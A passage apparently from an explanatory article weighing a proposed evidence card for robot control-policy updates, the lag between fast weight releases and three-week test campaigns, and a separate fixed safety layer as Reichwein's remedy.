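The card would make policies easier to compare and would take little effort to fill in. But it has no entry for memory or command age, and it would not have revealed the faulty driver, because the driver's p99 was normal. It should at least add the longest call and the number of calls tested. Ando acknowledges that no large study has shown that the proposed measures predict success in service, and that the proposal sets no universal limits. A study could test the proposal by checking whether robots with better evidence on updates later have fewer failures.

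A more serious objection is that policies change too fast for any such process. A version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs on the robot can adapt to a new body with a few hours of data. Reichwein argues that the faster a policy can be adapted to new bodies, the further its safety evidence falls behind. Reichwein's company has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. If a full test campaign takes three weeks and new weights arrive every two weeks, the team falls another week behind with each release. A card would not help, because the team must run the tests before filling one in.

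The maker can combine several updates into one release, but this delays fixes and makes faults harder to trace. Reichwein's solution is a separate safety layer with fixed limits and no learned components. For example, with the gate in the fenced aisle, a new policy does not affect the main protection against hitting people, so the maker can update the policy more often. Without such a layer, the maker has to finish testing each new policy before releasing it.
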